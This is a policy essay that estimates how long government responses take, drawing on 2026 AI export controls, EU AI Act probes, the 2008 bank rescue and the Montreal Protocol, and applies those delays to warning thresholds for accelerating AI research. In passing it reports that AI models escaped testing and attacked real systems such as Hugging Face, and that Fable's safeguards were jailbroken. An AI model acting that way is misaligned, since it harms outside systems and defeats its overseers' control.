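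### A one-day decision after two months of worry

On Tuesday, June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model, and by Friday night both were offline. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against hacking and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners.

Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on Thursday during a call about something else, and then told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, and at 1 p.m. gave the company 90 minutes to do so. The Commerce Department's export-control order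 arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and users lost access at about 10 p.m.

On this timeline, the government took about a day to decide, and the decision took effect in less than five hours.

But officials had worried about Mythos for much longer. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Anthropic had given about 50 organizations access to Mythos beyond the 111 that officials had approved, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* concludes that the jailbreak was only the last straw. If measured from April 7, when Anthropic published the system card for the first Mythos model,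 the decision took 66 days.

A broader response, the executive order on government access to new models, came on June 2, eight weeks after that system card. The voluntary framework it called for was still unfinished on July 1, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). The administration reportedly finalized it in early August, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. So this response took about two months to decide on and two more to set up. Implementation can take longer for a new procedure, which officials have to write first, than for an order to stop something, which can take effect the same day.

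The one-day decision also left almost no time to check the evidence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same software flaws as the jailbroken Fable. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. Whichever account is right, restoring Fable took 19 days.

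### The EU had not opened a case after four and a half months

The EU's response to that summer's hacking incidents has been much slower. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed similar incidents nine days later. Foo (2026) reported for Reuters that both companies had told the European Commission before going public, so the reporting delay was short and nearly all the time since counts as deliberation.

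The Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act against these companies began on August 2. On August 26, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported its first regulatory move, sending questions to more than 30 AI companies. By mid-October it had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents, because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). On December 6, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still studying their answers and might open formal proceedings that month or in January.

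The Commission had not yet decided whether to open a case 138 days after OpenAI's disclosure. Part of that time went to gathering evidence again, which a planner could easily forget to count. A regulator may not be able to rely on a finding it receives and may have to establish the facts itself.

The law is also unclear. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market, but the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) describes a dispute over whether it covers a model that escapes from a test and attacks real systems. A company that only does its research faster would have a stronger claim to the exemption, because no model has escaped.

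The Commission's first cases against Apple and Meta under another EU technology law, the Digital Markets Act, took 13 months from opening to decision (March 2024 to April 2025), and the companies then had 60 days to comply. The Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act, against the social network X, almost two years after opening proceedings. If the AI cases open about five months after the incidents and take as long as these, a decision would come 18 to 29 months after the Commission first heard of the problem.

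A company might change its behavior sooner to avoid a ruling. The European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with companies its first tool of choice. These can work quickly if a company is willing, but a planner can't rely on them to make an unwilling company slow its research.

### Laws can pass in 18 days, but most take much longer

The US bank rescue law of 2008 shows how quickly legislators can act in a crisis. The investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on September 15, 2008. Five days later the Treasury asked Congress for authority to buy up to $700 billion of troubled assets. The House of Representatives voted the plan down on September 29, and US share prices fell by at least 7% that day. The Senate passed a revised version on October 1. The House passed it on October 3, and President George W. Bush signed it the same day, 18 days after Lehman's bankruptcy. The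 first banks received money on October 28, 25 days after he signed it.

The investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in March. In April, nearly six months before the law passed, two Treasury officials, Phillip Swagel and Neel Kashkari, showed the chairman of the Federal Reserve an emergency plan for rescuing the banks. According to Bank Director's *Break the Glass*, they meant it only for a total meltdown of the financial system. Swagel (2009) recalls in *The Financial Crisis* that the government lacked legal authority for measures that might have helped, and that Congress was reluctant to grant it.

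The law's official record gives a third figure, 19 months from introduction to passage, which is misleading. It dates the introduction to March 2007 because the Senate put the rescue into an unrelated bill that the House had already approved. Anyone who collects episodes from legislative databases will run into such errors.

AI laws have moved at a more ordinary pace. California lawmakers introduced their first major bill on frontier AI in February 2024, and the governor vetoed it that September. He signed its successor, SB 53, in September 2025, nearly 20 months after the first bill was introduced, and it took effect three months later. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and companies have until January 2027 to prepare.

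The EU's AI Act took 38 months from proposal to adoption in June 2024, and the Commission had to wait another 26 months for its powers over general-purpose models. Agreed start dates can also slip. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the act's rules on high-risk uses from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 if technical standards were not ready, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.

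The estimate should also include unfinished bills. They give only a minimum time, but leaving them out makes legislation look faster than it is. A US bill to ban superintelligent AI, introduced in September 2026, is not yet law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, from May 2025, is not law either, and IFP still listed it as a bill more than a year later. Both would have to start again in the new Congress in January.

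### An international agreement took 13 years, or 28 months

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published evidence that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. Some countries restricted CFC spray cans over the next few years. In March 1985 governments signed a convention to cooperate on research, but it didn't require them to cut CFC production.

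Two months later, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on September 16, 1987, 28 months after that report and 13 years after the first warning. The protocol entered into force in January 1989, and its first limit on CFCs applied from that July, 21 months after adoption. That limit only required industrialized countries to freeze their consumption at the 1986 level. The original schedule didn't require them to halve it until the late 1990s, although later amendments required much faster cuts.

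Countries can agree faster than this. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests in August 1963, a little over nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and it entered into force about two months later. But they had already been negotiating a test ban for years, so the crisis sped up the end of a long process.

### What holds up a decision after someone has made it

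The 1963 treaty took effect quickly in part because the countries could check on each other from a distance. It banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections. The United States had begun Project Vela, a research program on detecting nuclear tests, in 1959.

AI has no equivalent yet. IFP describes several ways to check how another country uses its chips, such as measuring a data center's power draw or rerunning a small sample of its computations. None is mature, and by some optimistic counts barely 50 people worldwide work on the problem. According to IFP, a reliable agreement today would probably require large-scale inspections or data center shutdowns. Governments would therefore have to wait for better tools or accept one of these much blunter measures.

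The June order is a small example of a blunter measure. It restricted access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. The order took effect in five hours because Anthropic was willing to cut off everyone. Building a way to check nationality first would have taken much longer.

Governments also have few people who can do the technical work. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the 140 staff at the EU's AI Office worked on AI safety. Lawfare cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In the US, IFP wants CAISI to grow to 184 staff. A small team can deal with one company at a time, as CAISI did when it tested Fable's new safeguards in June, but a pacing rule would apply to every leading company at once.

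Court challenges can suspend a measure that has already taken effect. In March 2026 a federal judge blocked an earlier government ban on Anthropic's products, and an appeals court reversed that decision in April, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*. The June order might also have been vulnerable. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress hadn't designed the underlying powers for publicly accessible AI. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog considers other powers the government might have used, and notes that the Commerce Department had rescinded the rule that would have created an export category for model weights. Anthropic complied with the June order the same evening, but a company ordered to slow its core research would have more reason to fight.

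Developers can halt a training run within hours and lose little, because they save copies of the model throughout training. Moving the chips and researchers to something useful takes longer. A restriction on one project may also only shift the work to another, as happened when OpenAI restricted Astra. IFP's version of pacing depends on redirecting chips and staff, so companies would need suitable projects ready for them.

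Anthropic's experience suggests that a willing company needs about a month to reassign staff. In the month before Fable's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's safeguards by moving people from other teams. After the June order, it trained an improved filter and got the controls lifted in 18 days.

Some measures take legal effect long before they affect research. The law firm Faegre Drinker reports that New York's governor has imposed a one-year moratorium on data center permits. A halt like this could limit computing power in a few years, but it wouldn't affect chips already running. Estimates of implementation time should therefore include the delay between a measure taking legal effect and its first effect on research.

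### An early warning may not get a fast response

The three completed episodes show how much depends on the choice of starting point:

| Episode | Early warning to decision | Visible event to decision | Decision to effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls, 2026 | 66 days | 1 day | 5 hours |
| US bank rescue, 2008 | nearly 6 months | 18 days | 25 days |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 13 years | 28 months | 21 months |

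In each case, the decision took at least five times as long when measured from the early warning. A reading of 1.5x would resemble Molina and Rowland's paper more than Lehman's bankruptcy. After the House rejected the bank rescue, members could see the market's reaction within hours, and enough of them changed their votes to pass the law that week. A modest acceleration in AI research would produce no such shock, and skeptics could reasonably argue that it might fade.

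The left-hand column may exaggerate the problem, because the first warning is easy to find in hindsight. Nobody in 1974 had agreed to act if a chemist published such a paper. If officials have already agreed on a threshold and a response, much of the debate will have happened before the reading arrives. Governments also don't always wait for certainty. In the ozone case, they adopted the protocol before scientists had established that CFCs were causing the Antarctic ozone loss.

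There is no such agreement about AI research, however. IFP says the US government and the leading companies have not agreed on guidelines for managing a rapid acceleration. It is also unclear who would be in charge. In June, Bessent was leading the administration's response to Mythos, the Commerce Department issued the order, and the National Security Agency had been pressing for action separately. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommended that the US government define triggers for its emergency plans, practice using them, and decide in advance which agency does what.

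Wasil and colleagues also imagine how officials might react to an acceleration. In their scenario, AI has made research at one company two to three times faster, and a new model appears to be raising that to ten times. National security officials know about the idea of an intelligence explosion and don't dismiss it, but they consider other threats more urgent. This fictional scenario matches what happened in 2008, when the Treasury had a plan and Congress wasn't ready to act on it.

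The June order is a poor precedent in other ways. It applied to a single company, which the administration had been feuding with since a dispute over military use of its models. It also covered a product that had been on sale for three days. Limiting research at every leading company would cost far more and provoke more opposition, so officials would probably deliberate for longer.

On the other hand, all three episodes ended in action. A list of completed responses leaves out the many warnings that governments have ignored.

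### Planning figures for each type of action

How long a response takes depends more on the type of action than on its subject. These are rough estimates for a government that receives an early warning. The low figures apply only in a visible crisis or when a company is unusually cooperative.

| Type of action | Time to decide: low / central / high | Time to take effect: low / central / high | Central total |
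|---|---|---|---|
| Existing executive powers | 1 day / 2 months / 6 months | 5 hours / 1 month / 3 months | 3 months |
| Regulator's proceedings | 6 / 18 / 29 months | none / 2 / 12 months | 20 months |
| New legislation | 18 days / 18 months / 38 months | 25 days / 6 months / 26 months | 24 months |
| International agreement | 9 months / 28 months / 13 years | 2 / 21 / 36 months | 49 months |

For executive powers, the central deliberation time of two months comes from the two US decisions in June 2026, both measured from April 7. The high estimate comes from the Treasury's nearly six-month wait in 2008. The central implementation time falls between the same-day order and the two-month framework, and the high estimate adds a month for a court challenge.

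For regulators, the low figure assumes that a company concedes soon after a case opens, and the 12 months allows for appeals. The central figure for deciding on new legislation is slightly shorter than California's 20 months, and the six months for implementation is between California's three and New York's twelve. The high figures come from the EU's AI Act. For an international agreement, the 36 months is a guess at how long countries might need if they had to develop verification tools after signing. The 28-month central figure may be optimistic for an early warning, since it is measured from the discovery of the Antarctic ozone loss.

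The invented example at the start allowed five months for deliberation and implementation together. A government is likely to meet that deadline only by using existing executive powers, and it isn't clear that those powers cover the right activity. The June order controlled who could use two models, and its terms would have let Anthropic's American staff keep using them for research. If a government has no legal power to limit the research itself, the planner should use the two-year estimate for new legislation instead of the three-month estimate for an executive order.

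## Doing the subtraction

Once a planner has estimates of the endpoint and the delays, one line of arithmetic gives the last date on which the response process can start:

latest start = endpoint − total delay − safety margin

The planner then converts this date into a warning threshold by looking up the indicator's forecast value for that date. The conversion depends entirely on the forecast, so two planners who agree about every delay can still get very different thresholds if they use different forecasts.

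### Where the method comes from

Shops and warehouses use the same sum to decide when to reorder. In *Optimal Inventory Policy*, Arrow, Harris and Marschak (1951) considered a business whose goods sell at a known, steady rate. If deliveries are instant, the business should wait until its stock runs out. Otherwise, it should reorder when its remaining stock equals the rate of sale multiplied by the delivery time. A shop that sells 10 lamps a day and waits nine days for a delivery should therefore reorder when it has 90 lamps left. The delay doesn't affect how many lamps it should order.

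The idea was in business manuals by 1962, when IBM published *IMPACT Inventory Management Program and Control Techniques*. Its chapter on order points covers lead time, forecast usage, forecast error and the time between stock reviews. A separate chapter covers safety stock, the warehouse version of a safety margin.

Climate planners developed a similar method. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, start from the "adaptation tipping point", the conditions under which a measure such as a dike no longer meets its objectives. When this happens depends on how fast the climate changes, so they give a range of dates. In a simplified study of the Rhine delta, they estimate that current water management would be adequate for about 30 years. If its replacement took 10 years to build, the government would have to commit to it by about year 20.

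Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, call this "reasoning backwards" from the tipping point. Subtracting the lead time gives a "decision node", the latest moment to choose the next measure and still have it working in time. The signal has to come before that, because people need time to notice it and decide. After examining 238 papers in depth, Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation* that this approach was by then in wide use and moving from theory into practice.

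*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies the same subtraction to an AI treaty in which two countries agree to a pause. If one country secretly breaks the pause, the time the other has to react is the time the cheater needs to catch up minus the time needed to put a response in force. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so in Gan's example the catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months two years later. If a response took two months, the time left to react would shrink from 10 months to 3.7. A planner who did the subtraction only at the start would later overestimate the time left.

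The subtraction is harder for AI research than for the lamp shop or the Dutch dikes. The shop can count its stock exactly, and its sales rate doesn't change. Dutch water planners can accept a tipping point that is "roughly right", somewhere between 40 and 60 years away. An AI planner has perhaps a year, and has to work from a noisy indicator and a rate that may be rising.

### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose evaluation takes 4 months, reporting 0.5, deliberation 2.5 and implementation 2, for a total delay, L, of 9 months. The example uses 5x as the endpoint, although Anterola and colleagues proposed that pace as a threshold. It does not yet include a safety margin.

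If the speed multiple doubles every d months on its way to 5x, then:

warning threshold = 5 × 2^(−L/d)

L/d is the number of doublings that fit into the total delay, and the formula halves 5x once for each doubling. If d is 6 months, a nine-month delay contains 1.5 doublings. Halving 5x once gives 2.5x, and adjusting for the remaining half doubling gives about 1.8x.

The table counts months from the moment the pace first rises above 1x:

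| Pace doubles every | Reaches 5x in | Latest start | Warning threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | month 28 | month 19 | 3.0x |
| 6 months | month 14 | month 5 | 1.8x |
| 3 months | month 7 | two months before the acceleration begins | 0.6x |

The middle row's assumption is not extreme. Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate that if returns to research stay at their estimated levels after full automation, and nothing else slows progress, the pace will rise tenfold within about a year and a half, doubling every five to six months on average.

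With d = 6, the process starts when the true pace is 1.8x. Evaluators confirm the crossing four months later, when the pace is 2.8x. An official receives the finding at 3.0x and decides at 4.0x, and the measure takes effect at 5x. So an official who reads that AI progress has passed 1.8x should assume the pace is now about 3x. If the process did not start until 5x, the measure would take effect at 14x.

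Each month that an institution cuts from the total delay raises the threshold by about 12% when d = 6 and by about 26% when d = 3. Cutting the delay therefore helps more when acceleration is faster.

METR's whole interval for Anthropic, up to 2.8x, lies below the threshold for d = 12, but its central estimate of 1.9x is already slightly above the threshold for d = 6. Cotra's naive extrapolation gives much the same answer as d = 6. It reaches 5x in about June 2027, so a nine-month process would have had to start around September 2026, at about 1.7x, two months before METR published its findings. The delays and the endpoint are invented, so these results don't show that anyone is late. But plausible inputs can put the latest possible start date in the past, and planners have to be ready for that result.

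### When the threshold falls below 1x

The 0.6x in the last row is not a usable threshold, because the speed multiple starts at 1x and rises from there as AI speeds up research. The pace goes from 1x to 5x in seven months, and the response takes nine. Even if the alarm went off as soon as acceleration began, the response would be ready two months after the pace reached 5x. In this case, even perfect measurements of acceleration can't give enough warning.

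With an endpoint of 5x, the threshold stays above 1x only if the total delay is less than about 2.3 doubling times. If the delay is nine months, the pace must therefore take at least 3.9 months to double. In practice the doubling time must be longer, because evaluators can't distinguish 1.1x from no acceleration.

Most government responses take much longer than nine months. The next table adds four and a half months for evaluation and reporting to the central estimates of the time needed to decide on each type of action and put it into effect. "None" means the formula gives a figure below 1x.

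| Type of action | Total delay | Threshold if d = 12 | Threshold if d = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing executive powers | 7.5 months | 3.2x | 2.1x |
| Regulator's proceedings | 24.5 months | 1.2x | none |
| New legislation | 28.5 months | none | none |
| International agreement | 53.5 months | none | none |

For new legislation, the formula gives 0.96x at d = 12, so even the slow forecast leaves no usable threshold. These figures also assume that the international agreement works up to 5x, but it may fail well before that.

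A planner who gets "none" needs an indicator that changes earlier. Dutch water planners have the same problem with floods. Extreme river flows are so rare that a trend in them may not show up in time, so Haasnoot and colleagues suggest tracking average flows as a proxy. They generally recommend indicators near the start of the causal chain, which tend to be less noisy and change sooner, though decision-makers find them less convincing than visible damage.

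In AI research, the speed multiple is a late indicator, because progress speeds up only after AI becomes able to do research tasks and companies hand those tasks over. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose measuring the automation itself, along with any gap between the oversight that automated research needs and the oversight it gets. Chan, Winter and colleagues would have companies report the share of research contributions that AI produces and the pace of progress. Davidson's test of ten research tasks is another early indicator.

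The subtraction works the same way for these indicators, as long as the forecast covers them. Suppose that, under a forecast with d = 3, AI will manage three of Davidson's ten tasks two months before progress starts to accelerate. The warning threshold is then three tasks instead of Davidson's five. But the planner now depends on a second forecast, of how soon acceleration follows once AI reaches that level of ability.

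### Checking the result against the runaway model

A constant doubling time is convenient, but there is no particular reason for AI progress to follow one. In the runaway model, each doubling of the pace takes half as long as the one before. Working backwards from 5x, that model gives:

warning threshold = 5 / (1 + m × g × L)

As before, m is the returns to research effort minus the rate at which ideas get harder to find, and g is the growth rate of software at 5x, or 3.47 a year. L must also be in years, so nine months is 0.75.

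| m | m × g × L | Warning threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.52 | 3.3x |
| 0.5 | 1.30 | 2.2x |
| 1 | 2.60 | 1.4x |

These thresholds cover about the same range as the earlier ones, except that none falls below 1x. Even at m = 1, where the last doubling before 5x takes only three and a half months, the previous one takes seven. If every doubling took three and a half months, the threshold would be 0.8x. An acceleration that builds on itself therefore gives more warning than its final doubling time implies, provided that someone is monitoring it during the slow part.

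The calculation assumes that AI does all the research throughout the nine months before the endpoint. More likely, people would still be doing some of it for much of that time. The pace would then rise both because AI was improving and because it was taking over more of the work. That would make the climb to 5x steeper and the right threshold lower, so the figures in the table are probably too high. They also describe software alone, not the overall speed multiple.

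### Testing a threshold that already exists

A planner can also run the sum backwards, to find out how slow a response can be if someone has already chosen the threshold:

longest workable delay = d × log₂(endpoint / threshold)

A 2x threshold, like Anthropic's, is 1.3 doublings below 5x. If 5x is the right endpoint, a 2x threshold leaves about 16 months to respond when the pace doubles every year, eight months when it doubles every six months, and four when it doubles every three. The nine-month process in the example would finish about a month too late if the pace doubled every six months.

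Davidson's danger level of 3x and warning level of 2x are only 0.6 doublings apart, which leaves seven months at d = 12 and three and a half at d = 6. Detecting 2x by his rules would take most of that time or longer. If software progress holds steady at 1x and then starts doubling in speed every six months, his shorter rule, a year's worth of progress in six months, is met when the true pace is 2.8x, about three weeks before it reaches 3x. His longer rule, three years' worth in 18 months, is met at 4.6x, nearly four months after the danger level. A company following the longer rule could therefore be warned too late even without the sudden jump that worried Davidson.

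### Adding a safety margin

So far, each delay has been a single number. In reality any of them could overrun, and a planner who uses the averages will be late about half the time. Suppose the four delays vary independently around their averages in bell curves:

| Stage | Average | Standard deviation | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 4 months | 1.5 | 5.9 |
| Reporting | 0.5 months | 0.25 | 0.8 |
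| Deliberation | 2.5 months | 1.5 | 4.4 |
| Implementation | 2 months | 1 | 3.3 |

For independent delays, the standard deviation of the total is the square root of the sum of the squares:

√(1.5² + 0.25² + 1.5² + 1²) = 2.4 months

The 90th percentile of a bell curve is 1.28 standard deviations above the average, so the total delay has a 90% chance of being less than 9 + 3 = 12 months. The extra three months are the safety margin, which lowers the threshold from 1.8x to 1.25x when d = 6.

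If the four stages are independent, they are unlikely to all run badly over, because a slow evaluation will often go with a normal deliberation. Adding up the last column of the table assumes that they all do, and gives about 14.5 months and a threshold of 0.9x. A planner who relied on that total would give up on measured acceleration when a usable threshold still existed.

A threshold of 1.25x is of limited use because, with the measurement error assumed earlier, a six-month average would exceed it in about three checks out of ten even if AI wasn't speeding anything up. Under the same conditions, the average would exceed 1.8x in about one check in 20. The lower threshold leaves a margin for slow institutions, but it causes more false alarms.

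Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Some earlier writers on inventories had fixed an acceptable probability of running out of stock. Arrow and colleagues pointed out that any such figure implies a judgment about how harmful running out would be, and they included an explicit penalty for it in their model. Choosing the 90th percentile involves the same kind of implicit judgment. It makes sense for a first step that wastes little if the alarm is false, such as an investigation or a warning to officials. For an immediate halt to research, a planner might accept a smaller margin.

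Haasnoot and colleagues grade signals by strength. They call a trend strong if chance would produce it less than 5% of the time, and weak if chance would produce it up to 25% of the time. A weak signal is enough to start preparations or further study, while large investments normally wait for a strong one. An AI planner could likewise begin a review at 1.25x and hold off on larger commitments until the signal is stronger. The months spent waiting for that stronger signal would then count toward the total delay.

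The bell curves are probably too optimistic because delays are lopsided. A decision that normally takes two and a half months can't come more than two and a half months early, but it can easily come a year late. A planner with records of past delays should use the 90th percentile of those delays instead.

### Common errors

A planner can set the threshold too low by counting the averaging period twice. When the true pace reaches 1.8x with d = 6, a six-month average is still only 1.3x and takes nearly three more months to reach 1.8x. The four-month evaluation delay already includes this lag, so the rule should trigger when the average reaches 1.8x. A planner who lowers the trigger to 1.3x without shortening the evaluation delay counts the lag twice and will start almost three months early. Adding the whole six-month averaging period to the nine-month total is a larger error. It gives 15 months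 and a threshold of 0.9x, which wrongly implies that no warning is possible. The wait between measurements should also be counted only once, either in the evaluation delay or on its own line.

Adding up the lengths of overlapping stages overstates the total delay, which runs from the start of the first stage to the end of the last. If officials do two months of their deliberating while the evaluators are still at work, the total is seven months, not nine, and the threshold rises to 2.2x. Ignoring an overlap makes the alarm too early, but assuming one that doesn't happen makes it too late, which is usually worse. A planner should therefore count only overlaps that the institutions have agreed to or practiced. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn of another risk, that rapid progress could rush decision-makers into poorly informed responses, such as restrictions that are too broad or unenforceable.

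Haasnoot and colleagues assumed in their Rhine study that the climate and the economy would change in a straight line. That is a reasonable start for a problem that takes decades, but for AI it could be disastrous. With d = 6, the pace rises from 1.25x to 1.8x in three months, or about 0.17x a month. A planner who extends that line expects 5x in 19 months, when it is nine months away. The planner subtracts nine months for delays, waits ten months before acting, and has a measure in force when the pace is about 15x.

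Fitting a constant doubling time is better, but it fails if the doublings are getting shorter. In the runaway model with m = 1, the pace nine months before the 5x endpoint is 1.4x, growing at a rate that would double it in almost nine months. A planner who measured that rate perfectly and assumed it would last would expect 5x in 16 months. A measure timed to that forecast would arrive seven months late, after the model's pace has become infinite.

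Gan's illustrative scenario follows the same pattern. AI takes 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. It covers the first half of that distance in about 15 months and the second half in about three. Someone at the halfway point who expected the second half to take as long as the first would overestimate the remaining time by about a year.

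**It is a mistake to treat the delays as independent when one crisis can lengthen them all.** The 12-month figure depends on slow stages usually being offset by normal ones. But the same few specialists may have to check the evidence, brief the officials and draft the order. If a war or a financial crash takes them away, every stage slows at once. A legal dispute with the company could also delay both the evaluators' access and the final measure.

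| How the delays move together | 90th percentile of the total | Threshold if d = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 12 months | 1.25x |
| Correlation of 0.5 between every pair | 13.4 months | 1.06x |
| In perfect lockstep | 14.5 months | 0.9x |

Adding up the separate 90th percentiles also gives the 14.5 months in the last row, so that shortcut is correct only if the delays always overrun together. Delays in real institutions are somewhere between independent and fully correlated, and a planner with no data on the correlation could reasonably use the middle row. A visible crisis in AI might speed up every stage, but a planner can't count on one happening that early.

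## Planning for the median or for the fast tail

Suppose the median forecast window is 18 months, the 10th percentile is 6 months and the total delay is 9 months. A planner who works from the median has nine months before the response process must start, while one who works from the fast tail should have started it three months ago. The two can disagree about when to start even if they accept the same forecast and the same estimate of the delay.

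People who plan for the median and people who plan for the fast tail disagree about how bad it is to be early compared with late. *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018) argues that a forecast is the whole distribution, and that the right number to pick from it depends on how bad each kind of error is. The median is the best pick if being a month late is exactly as bad as being a month early. Few people who worry about an intelligence explosion would accept that the two are equally bad.

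### Weighing early months against late ones

Let a be the cost of each month that the response is in force before anyone needs it, and b the cost of each month that it is late. Suppose the planner considers putting the response off by one more month. If the endpoint is still ahead, this saves a. If the endpoint has already passed, it costs b. Write F for the chance that the endpoint comes before the response. The best date is the one where the expected saving equals the expected cost:

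a × (1 − F) = b × F, so F = a / (a + b)

The planner should accept a chance of being late equal to the loss from being early divided by the sum of the losses from being early and being late. If the loss from being late is nine times as large, that chance is 1/(1 + 9), so the response should take effect at the 10th percentile of the endpoint date. Likewise, a newspaper seller who loses $1 on every unsold copy and $9 on every missed sale should stock enough copies to run out one day in ten. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) traces the rule back to at least 1978 and mentions its use by grid operators, who must decide how much reserve power to hold.

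Two percentiles don't fix a whole distribution. Suppose the logarithms of the windows follow a bell curve, which gives a long slow end and puts the 90th percentile at 54 months. The rule then gives these dates:

| Cost of a month late, compared with a month early | Percentile | Response in force by | Process starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same | 50th | month 18 | month 9 |
| 2 times | 33rd | month 12 | month 3 |
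| 4 times | 20th | month 9 | today |
| 9 times | 10th | month 6 | 3 months ago |
| 99 times | 1st | month 2.5 | 6.5 months ago |

Nobody has measured a or b, but planners in this example don't need precise figures. Anyone who thinks being late is at least four times as bad as being early should start at once, whether they put the ratio at 5 or 100.

The rule treats every late month as equally bad, which probably understates the harm of being late. If the endpoint is a pace of 5x, the first late month brings five months of baseline progress, and later months bring more if the pace is still rising. That is a reason to plan for an earlier percentile than the formula gives. The rule also assumes that the response works if it arrives on time and that it doesn't change when the endpoint arrives, although slowing research is meant to delay the endpoint. Finally, the planner has to measure the harms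 of acting early and acting late in the same units, which means comparing lost medical research with, say, a stolen model.

### When a day late is as bad as a year late

A security upgrade that arrives the day after thieves copy a model's weights is as useless as one that arrives a year later. For cases like this, let C be a single fixed loss that follows whenever the endpoint comes first. Waiting another month saves a, but risks C. The size of the risk is the hazard rate, h, which is the chance that the endpoint arrives in the coming month if it hasn't arrived yet. Waiting is worthwhile as long as h × C is less than a, so the response should be in force once

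h = a / C

If missing the endpoint is as bad as 50 months of acting too early, the response should be in force when the monthly chance of the endpoint arriving reaches 2%. The process has to start nine months earlier, when that chance may still be close to zero, so the planner needs to forecast it nine months ahead.

This rule assumes that the hazard keeps rising. In the example, the hazard climbs from under 1% in month 2 to 4% between months 6 and 7, then levels off at about 5%. If missing the endpoint is as bad as 25 early months, the process should have started two and a half months ago. If it is only as bad as 18, the hazard never gets high enough to justify acting. So a small disagreement about C can matter more than a large one about the forecast.

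Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies hazard rates to an irreversible loss of control over AI. Gan starts from an AI Futures Project proposal in which outside assessors would estimate each company's risk of causing such a catastrophe and the government would cap it, for example at 1% a month. In Gan's scenario, AI takes 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at virtually everything. The combined hazard from three companies starts at about 0.5% a month and passes Gan's combined ceiling of about 5% a month in month 13. Three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. To finish by month 13, a nine-month process would have to start in month 4, when the hazard is still only 0.8% a month by Gan's formulas.

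The curve is based on the AI Futures Project's judgments, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Gan notes that median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%.

A cap also implies a value for C. By the hazard rule, someone who accepts a risk of 1% a month but nothing higher is treating a catastrophe as no worse than 100 months of pacing, or a little over eight years. Many people would say that permanently losing control of AI is far worse than that. A defender of the cap could answer that pacing doesn't remove all the danger, since existing models stay in use. If a month of pacing removes only half the risk, the same cap implies a C of 200 months.

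### Why fast cases deserve extra weight

The strongest reason to plan for the fast tail is that some losses are permanent, while most precautions can be reversed. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a dangerous technology that nobody can undo once it exists. Restraint today preserves the option to stop later if people learn that the technology is too dangerous to develop further, and that option has value even if nobody ever uses it.

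The planner will also have less evidence in a fast case. With a reading every two months, an 18-month window allows nine readings and a six-month window allows three. A trend fitted to three readings is about five times less precise than one fitted to nine. If evaluation takes four months, only two months of the six-month window remain when the planner gets the finding. So a planner can't count on recognizing a fast case in time to switch plans.

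Better tests may not solve this problem. Toner and colleagues arrange research tasks on a ladder, from lowest to highest: engineering, conducting experiments, coming up with ideas, and setting research strategy. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs and warn that data on those rungs may appear only shortly before full automation.

Davidson added his test of research tasks to the 2x warning to plan for sudden acceleration. He says the first version of the test could be very conservative and cover only basic tasks. A company might then pause for a model that turns out to be harmless, but he accepts that so the warning still works if acceleration is fast.

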